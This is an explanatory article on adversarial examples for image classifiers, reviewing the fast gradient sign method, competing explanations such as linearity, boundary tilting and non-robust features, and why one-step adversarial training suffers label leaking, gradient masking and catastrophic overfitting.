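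*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) makes this condition more precise. For a smooth loss, the loss after the sign step falls short of the maximum in the ball by an error of order ε². Halving a small ε roughly halves the increase in loss but cuts the error bound to a quarter, so the step is nearly optimal once ε is small enough. The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller ε must be, and *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that the loss of an undefended network is strongly curved in some directions.

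### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on several kinds of classifier. Most of the deep ones were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
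| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% |

The logistic regression model had misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered digits. The attack made it far less accurate than random guessing, which would give an error of 50% with two classes. With ten classes, guessing would give an error of 90%, close to the figures for the maxout networks. But these networks were highly confident in their wrong labels, giving them an average probability of 97.6% on MNIST and 96.6% on CIFAR-10. Softmax regression made more errors but was less confident in them, at 79.3%.

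An ε of 0.25 is large for an attack on a linear classifier. In Korotkova and Katrutsa's experiments, the accuracy of a ten-class linear model on MNIST fell from 92.7% to 16.6% at ε = 0.05 and to 0.4% at 0.1. The small convolutional network in Inkawhich's tutorial still classified 90.6% of the digits correctly at 0.1, compared with 98.7% of the unaltered digits. Its accuracy fell to 32.5% at 0.25 and 16.5% at 0.3.

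In the best-known result from 2014, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with a probability of 57.7%, then "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3% after each pixel value was changed by about one brightness level. Goodfellow and colleagues also show the pattern of signs as a separate image, which GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with a probability of only 8.2%, so the pattern alone did not produce the gibbon label. The example shows that such a small change can be enough to change the label, but a success rate can't be estimated from one image, and GoogLeNet was not very confident in the "panda" label to begin with.

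### Larger budgets and small gains on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested one untargeted step against an undefended network on ImageNet. The network's error was about 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels, so a sixteenfold increase in ε changed the error by only about six percentage points.

The next table gives the accuracy remaining after one step. The ImageNet rows come from Kurakin and colleagues, who tested Inception v3 models from two separate training runs, one per row. The CIFAR-10 rows come from Korotkova and Katrutsa, who tested ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

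| Network and attack | Clean | 2 levels | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, untargeted | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Inception v3, towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% | – | – |
| ResNet-56, untargeted | 94.4% | – | – | 50.7% | 41.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Vision Transformer, untargeted | 97.3% | – | – | 22.6% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

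On ImageNet, the first two levels of ε caused most of the accuracy loss. The CIFAR-10 networks lost more accuracy as ε grew, but the Vision Transformer's losses shrank with each doubling of ε as its accuracy approached the 10% expected from guessing.

A larger ε gains so little because it doesn't change the direction of the attack. The gradient at the original image fixes the signs, and ε only sets how far the image moves along that line. In a two-class linear model, each further step along the line lowers the score by the same amount, so a large enough ε always succeeds unless clipping prevents it. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the line, so if a short step doesn't cause an error, a longer one takes the image into a region where the original signs may no longer be right.

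The row for the least likely class shows this most clearly, because accuracy rises from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubles from 8 levels to 16. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, since the larger ball contains the smaller one. The attack overshot on some images where a shorter step would have fooled the classifier. At 16 levels, accuracy fell to 0.7% when Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps towards the least likely class and recomputed the gradient each time, so the ball did contain adversarial examples for almost every image.

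In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured how much single-step and many-step attacks differ. On a standard Inception v3, one step towards the least likely class reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13. If both perturbations moved every pixel value by the full ε, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that they moved about 57% of the values in the same direction, compared with 50% by chance.

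Newer networks show a similar gap. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), a one-step attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 80.1% to 52.5%, while a many-step attack reduced it to 9.7%. The one-step attack lowered accuracy less even though it distorted the images much more, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14 decibels against 38 for the many-step attack (a higher ratio means less distortion).

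In their earlier tests on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues raised ε to 128 levels, half the full range. Accuracy stayed roughly constant up to 32, then slowly fell to almost zero. They attribute this fall to the noise, which at such budgets destroys the content of the picture until even people can't recognise it. An error at 128 levels is therefore poor evidence that the gradient pointed in a useful direction.

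## Is excessive linearity the reason the attack works?

FGSM treats the loss as linear around the image, and one step on that assumption fools undefended networks on many of their test images. Goodfellow and colleagues drew a larger conclusion from this success, which was that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Their argument has three premises:

1. Near an image, a network's scores change almost linearly with the pixel values.
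2. In a linear model, many tiny changes that push a score the same way add up, and the total grows with the number of inputs.
3. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights.

If networks are nearly linear and small changes add up, almost every image should have adversarial examples close to it. If different models also have similar weights, adversarial examples made for one should fool the others.

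The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a single linear step often finds an adversarial example, which the error rates from 2014 support for undefended networks. The second is that linearity is the root cause of adversarial examples. The attack's success doesn't establish this, because an attack based on a linear approximation could work well even if something else caused the weakness it exploits.

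### How linear networks are near an image

Engineers make networks behave linearly on purpose, because this makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), standard in many image classifiers, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces. Older networks used units with an S-shaped graph, and designers tuned them to stay mostly in its nearly straight middle.

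Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 back and forth along the gradient-sign direction and plotted a maxout network's ten scores against ε. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. This is good evidence that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets, but weaker evidence for the linear explanation, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction and the plot covers only one image.

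Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a far-from-linear model that gives a class a high probability only near a stored centre. FGSM at ε = 0.25 still caused an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They count this as resistance, since the network's confidence at least drops when the attack causes an error. But its confidence also drops when a digit changes in harmless ways, and they acknowledge that it generalises poorly for this reason. They tried deeper versions too, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data.

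Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured linearity directly. Their algorithm follows the straight line between two images and finds every point where a piecewise linear network switches from one linear formula to another. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM images that the network misclassified, and to lines of the same length in random directions. In normally trained networks, the FGSM lines typically crossed more linear regions per unit of length than the random lines. The median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

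Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the linear explanation doesn't require both images to lie in one region, since it would be enough for the gradient to stay roughly constant from region to region. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line between the two images, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This is strong evidence against near-linearity over a whole FGSM step. The step can still succeed when the gradient changes this much, as long as the loss ends up high enough, and every FGSM image in the experiment had fooled the network.

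Near-linearity can be proved for some networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies untrained networks with random weights, which output a single number and predict a class from its sign. If the input has d values and an L2 norm of √d, the output and the L2 norm of its gradient are both around 1 in size. The attack takes a step using the gradient itself instead of its signs. The gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d, so a step of roughly constant length changes the predicted class while the network is still nearly linear. Up to a constant factor, that step is √d times shorter than the input, or 388 times shorter for an image with 150,528 values. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives a similar result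 for a wider range of activation functions.

Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The theorems do show that one step can suffice, and why, but training may completely change a network's geometry. Bubeck and colleagues point out that some trained networks resist one-step attacks but still fail against many-step attacks, which they regard as a challenge for theory.

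### How small changes add up

In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step changes the score by εmn. The limit ε on each pixel doesn't depend on n, so Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that, with enough inputs, many imperceptible changes can add up to one large change in the output. They compare this to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message in, for example, a picture. The model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even if the rest of the picture is much stronger.

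Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score also grows with n. The earlier worked example had 784 inputs, weights of ±0.05 and a score of 3.0, and a budget of 0.077 was enough to bring the score to zero. A photograph with 150,528 values has 192 times as many inputs. With the same weights and the same kind of image, an attack at ε = 0.1 would change the score by about 753 instead of 3.92, but the original score would be 576 instead of 3.0, so the attacker would still need a budget of 0.077.

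One test of the linearity explanation used MNIST's 3s and 7s, enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions did not help the attacker.

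Enlarging a digit is a special case, however, because the new pixels repeat information from their neighbours. Each weight still matches the image as well as before, so the score grows in proportion to n. If the weights were unrelated to the image, positive and negative contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would grow only like √n. The effect of the attack would then outgrow the score by a factor of √n, as happens in Bubeck and colleagues' random networks. How much an attacker gains from higher dimension therefore depends on how closely the weights match the images, which a formula containing only ε, m and n leaves out.

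### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem in which adversarial examples don't occur. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and people would also see that image as halfway between the two. So linear behaviour with 10,000 inputs is not sufficient for adversarial examples. (Goodfellow and colleagues make the stronger claim that it is sufficient in one place, and in another say only that a linear model "can have" them.)

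Their own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary. Suppose each input has two values. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the second is almost always near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical input. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ makes almost the same predictions, because 100x₂ rarely exceeds a few tenths. But its boundary is so close that an attacker can cross it by changing x₂ by about 0.01. Measuring test accuracy would not expose this weakness, because x₂ almost never varies that much in natural data.

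Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. Natural images leave plenty of room for it because they vary very little in many directions of pixel space. To show how training could produce a tilt, they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. With suitable regularisation, the support vector machine's weights still pointed almost directly from one class average to the other. Without regularisation, it fitted every noise image exactly, and its weights pointed about 87° away from that direction. Small, noise-like perturbations, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, could then change its answer, although the classifier was still linear.

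They suspect that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks, and that better regularisation might remove them. But when they rescaled each MNIST pixel before training, the tilt became stronger than in any model trained on the raw pixels, while the test error fell to 1.2%. This result fits their explanation poorly, because overfitting would normally raise the test error.

### Shared weights or shared features

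When an adversarial example transfers, the models it fools tend to give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest this happens because all networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. They attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave the resulting images to a softmax regression model, which is linear, and to a shallow RBF network. Among images that both it and the maxout network misclassified, the softmax model gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network.

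The difference between the two figures supports the linear explanation, but the test can't separate the effect of linearity from the effect of the digits themselves. A distorted 4 may look more like a 9 than a 1 to almost any classifier, linear or not. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would give agreement in 11% of cases, so even the RBF network agreed far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues say their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

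"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" rules out the idea that the attack exploits quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. An average of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack was designed against the whole group, and 87.9% when it was designed against only one of them. However, the networks differed only in their random seeds, so they may have had far more in common than separately designed models do.

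Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the shared mistakes to the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can then change those patterns without people seeing a difference.

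To test this, they chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. An image labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
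|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog is labeled "cat", for example, a network that relied on what people see would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real cats. This counts against Tanay and Griffin's overfitting proposal, because patterns that come from overfitting shouldn't help with new photographs.

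Shared fragile features would also explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on such relabelled images, and the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several initially sceptical research groups replicated the main findings and largely extended them. One participant, Preetum Nakkiran, also constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues therefore accept that fragile features are only one source of adversarial examples.

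Their account overlaps with the linear one. A weighted sum of thousands of pixels, each with a small weight, can predict the label well even though a sign step can change its prediction. The linear classifier's score is then itself a fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues add that a model would learn these weights because they improve accuracy on real images.

### The size of a class's region

A more recent account considers all the images that a network assigns to a class, instead of its behaviour near one photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all images to which it gives a "cat" probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then estimate how many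 dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of values per image and the λs are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and D if they vary equally in all of them.

| Network | Values per image | Dimensions of the network's class | Dimensions of natural images in a class |
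|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

(The threshold for ImageNet was 80%. CLIP matches images with written descriptions, so its threshold was a similarity score. A string of random letters gave about the same dimension as a real description.)

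Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so every photograph lies close to the region of every other class. Their account predicts that more robust networks have classes with fewer dimensions, and they found this pattern among 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Even the most robust had classes with about 250 dimensions. Almost all the sampled images looked like noise, except for a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer from the classes with the fewest dimensions in the most robust networks.

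This account doesn't require the gradient to stay constant. Salvatore and colleagues think linearity doesn't easily explain why many-step attacks work better, which suggests that local nonlinearity matters. They also argue that fragile features alone can't explain why the entire region shrinks in robust networks.

However, this measurement partly reflects how vulnerable a network is. Uniform noise already has a participation ratio close to D. If a tiny change is enough for a fragile network to confidently classify the noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and keep nearly all their dimensions. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave more of a common pattern in the samples. The correlation between robustness and dimension is therefore less surprising than it first appears. Salvatore and colleagues also did not train networks to have smaller regions, so the correlation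 doesn't show whether smaller regions would make networks robust.

The geometric model explains the trend better than it explains the actual distances. It represents each class region as an ellipsoid in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times as far as a corner of the epsilon ball at 8/255 is from its center. In real fragile networks, the class regions are much closer than that.

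A linear classifier's class regions also have as many dimensions as the input space, because each contains everything on one side of a flat boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that networks classify random noise confidently. Their maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of noise images, and softmax regression did so for 59.8%. They attributed this confidence to linearity, since linear scores become more extreme as an image moves away from the training data.

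### Linearity as a cause

If linearity were the root cause, every linear network should be vulnerable. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested linear networks on an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the class with the most evidence is correct, so the right answer can be recalculated after any perturbation. When a network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, it had to represent the classes by overlapping directions (superposition). Evidence for one class then affected the scores of others, and attacks succeeded. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions did not overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any ε tested.

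Both networks were linear, so linearity can't explain the difference. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that linearity lets an attacker find sensitive directions with a gradient, while the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. Similar arrangements also made attacks transfer between networks. When correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data didn't constrain the arrangement.

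Their evidence from real images is weaker. In Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on other classes when the final layer had only two dimensions. The correlation was only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

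Training for robustness also tends to make networks more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines in input space in networks trained to resist attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the opposite when they called for more nonlinear models. The finding is still compatible with their formula, which gives the change in a linear model's score as εmn, so a linear model can resist the attack if m is small enough. A network that is nearly linear around an image is hard to fool if it is also nearly flat there, so steepness matters as well as linearity.

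Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the linear explanation. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models through the Lens of Intermediate Spectral Subspaces* (2026) still lists local linearity among the proposed causes, along with the geometry of decision boundaries, fragile features and weight matrices that greatly amplify certain inputs.

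## Why surviving the one-step attack does not show robustness

If FGSM fails to fool a network on some image, the epsilon ball around that image may contain no adversarial examples, or FGSM may have missed them. FGSM tests only one point in the ball, the one that would maximize the loss if the loss gradient were constant across the ball. A network can therefore resist FGSM because its gradient varies, even when other points in the ball would fool it. Training on FGSM examples can cause this, and networks trained this way at first looked far more robust than they were.

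### Attacks as upper bounds

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust at an image, but a failed attack proves nothing. So, for any attack,

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that the loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and that the attack is designed to make this bound as high as possible.

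Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if an image counts as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the first attack fools images 1 to 40 and the second fools images 30 to 60. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 69% under the second, but only 40 images survive both.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. All three attack figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy at this ε. The lowest, 45.8%, is the tightest, but a better attack could lower it.

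### From one step to many

The obvious way to improve FGSM is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method (BIM):

1. Start from the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Clip every value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
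5. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" set the step size α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in brightness levels. For ε = 8, that gives 10 steps.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually differs only in where it starts. Instead of starting from x, it draws each pixel value at random from the permitted interval. "Projection" means returning to the nearest permitted image, which for this ball is the clipping in step 4. (The name comes from minimisation. The attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

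For a pixel at level 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the permitted interval runs from 92 to 108. PGD might start this pixel at 105. If its gradient is positive for two steps, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which clipping brings back to 108. If changes to the other pixels then make its gradient negative, the next step moves it to 106. FGSM can only move this pixel to 92 or 108, unless its gradient is exactly zero.

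The steps together must be large enough to reach the edge of the ball, but each must be small enough to follow the changing gradient. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of two levels each, which total 14 levels, in a ball that extends eight levels in each direction. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they took 40 steps of 0.01.

The random start also lets the attacker rerun PGD from different points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD.

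Restarts still lowered accuracy in their own MNIST results, from 93.2% after one 40-step run to 90.4% after twenty. With twenty runs of 100 steps, accuracy was 89.3%. Restarts help because two runs can end with similar losses but on opposite sides of the boundary between classes, and an attacker needs only one success per image.

### Putting the attack inside training

Written out, Mądry and colleagues' training objective is to

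minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and the pairs (x, y) are images with their correct labels. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. If the defender could push the worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network.

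The defender runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, then holds the altered images fixed and takes an ordinary training step on them. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth losses and exact maximisers, because the gradient at the worst perturbation then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss fell steadily during training.

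Training against PGD takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass. Replacing PGD with FGSM removes most of this work, but then training lowers the loss at only one corner of each ball. A low loss at that corner implies a low loss elsewhere in the ball only if the corner is close to the worst point.

### The same networks under three attacks

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of CIFAR-10 networks under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks). The table's left column lists published variants of one-step training. The figures are accuracies at the end of training, with ε = 16/255.

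| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGrad | 75.6% | 44.9% | 31.8% | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| NuAT | 75.3% | 45.3% | 34.9% | 23.4% | 18.1% |
| PBD-MEP | 64.2% | 45.3% | 39.3% | 31.9% | 22.4% |
| FGSM-MEP | 82.4% | 71.2% | 13.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ZeroGrad, NuAT and PBD-MEP networks are almost equally accurate under FGSM, but PBD-MEP is twice as accurate as ZeroGrad under AutoAttack. The two networks with the highest accuracy under FGSM have no robustness, so choosing among these five by FGSM accuracy would mean choosing the worst. The perturbation budget is twice the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which probably makes the gaps larger.

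### The first networks trained on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

½ loss(x, y) + ½ loss(x + ε sign(g), y).

Here g is the gradient at x under the current weights. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The direction of the perturbations was essential, because training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% to 90%. Adversarial training also lowered the test error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one comparison.

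Goodfellow and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network only against one-step attacks. When it misclassified an adversarial example, it still gave the wrong label an average probability of 81.4%. It also made slightly more errors on FGSM examples made for the network without adversarial training (19.6%) than on those made for itself. This is odd, because an attacker who knows a network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

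Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step training to ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch with adversarial versions made by one step towards the least likely class. At ε = 8 levels, this raised accuracy under the same one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. But the training gave little or no protection against two many-step attacks. Accuracy was 3.0% under a many-step attack towards the least likely class, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network, and 23.5% under BIM, compared with 26.4% for the undefended network.

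### Label leaking

Training on ordinary FGSM examples gave Kurakin and colleagues a stranger result.

| One-step attack in training and testing | Clean | 2 levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, which uses the correct label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained with FGSM classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images, because the attacker may leave any image unchanged. The network's accuracy under FGSM was therefore higher than its worst-case accuracy, so it does not show robustness.

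FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. In the logistic regression model for MNIST's 3s and 7s, every 3 gets the same pattern and every 7 gets its negative, so the perturbation alone identifies the digit. A deep network's perturbations vary more from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe they are still regular enough for the network to learn to recognise them during training. They call this label leaking, and they count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

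The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label. It also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM in its usual form, and suggest replacing the correct label with the network's own prediction. In training, however, this substitution removed most of the benefit of adversarial training as well as the effect. At ε = 8 levels, a network trained that way had an accuracy of 40.9% under FGSM, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training.

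Label leaking explains little of the 2014 MNIST result. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the network, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits.

### Gradient masking

One step towards the least likely class doesn't use the correct label, so label leaking can't explain why Kurakin and colleagues' preferred network resisted it. Tramèr and colleagues traced the resistance to the training objective. When training uses a one-step attack in place of the true maximum of the loss within the epsilon-ball, a network can achieve the same low training loss either by becoming robust throughout the ball or by developing a loss surface on which the one-step attack produces a harmless perturbation.

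For example, suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 0.05 at one end of a line through the ball and 3 at the other. If a small bump near the image makes the loss rise at first towards the 0.05 end, FGSM moves that way and fails. The loss is still high at the other end, but the gradient at the image points away from it. This is an example of gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain nearby.

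Tramèr and colleagues found signs of such bumps in the ImageNet network. A one-step attack reached on average only 7% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, compared with 19% on the undefended Inception v3. The two attacks' perturbations were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the undefended network. The average size of the gradient had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.

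An attacker can get past a small bump in the loss by moving a short distance at random before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half of a 16/256 budget to move each pixel value up or down at random, and the other half to take an ordinary gradient-sign step from there. The attack still computes only one gradient. The next table gives the error rates on ImageNet.

| Network | One step | Random move, then one step | Two gradient steps |
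|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images, and the original attack raised that error rate by less than five percentage points. Adding the random move raised it by another 38 points. On this network, starting with the random move worked better than starting with a step along the gradient, but this was not true on Inception-ResNet v2.

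Transferred examples also revealed the masking. One-step examples made for an undefended Inception v4 caused an error rate of 36.3% on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 26.6% for the direct white-box attack. The black-box attack did better with less information because the undefended network's gradients still gave useful directions for the attack. The 2014 results had shown the same oddity. Examples made for the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, which suggests that the training had damaged the attack itself. Tramèr and colleagues advise testing every defence with both white-box and black-box attacks.

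Their remedy was to take some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training can't influence. This reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but did little against many-step white-box attacks. Training with a random first step wasn't enough either. On MNIST, a network trained that way correctly classified over 90% of examples from the same attack, but only 18.0% of those from twenty-step PGD.

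### Catastrophic overfitting

For several years most researchers considered one-step training a failure. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that it could work in *Fast is better than free*. They start from a random point anywhere in the ball, take a gradient-sign step that can be longer than ε, and clip the result to the ball. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

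| Starting point in training | Step size | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The two zeros come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During training, a network first becomes moderately robust, then loses nearly all its robustness to many-step attacks within one epoch (one pass through the training images), while still resisting the one-step attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which this happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the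 network would have seemed more robust to someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. FGSM from the original image reaches only corners of the cube, and so does a step of 16/255 from any point in the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the suggestion by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners is harmless if the attack finds effective ones.

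They argue instead that a random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of 1.25ε, clipping leaves a typical change of about 0.89ε per pixel value instead of ε, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, close to the 45.6% reached with one. With the full step of 8/255, it reached only 36.4%, even though they stopped training before the collapse.

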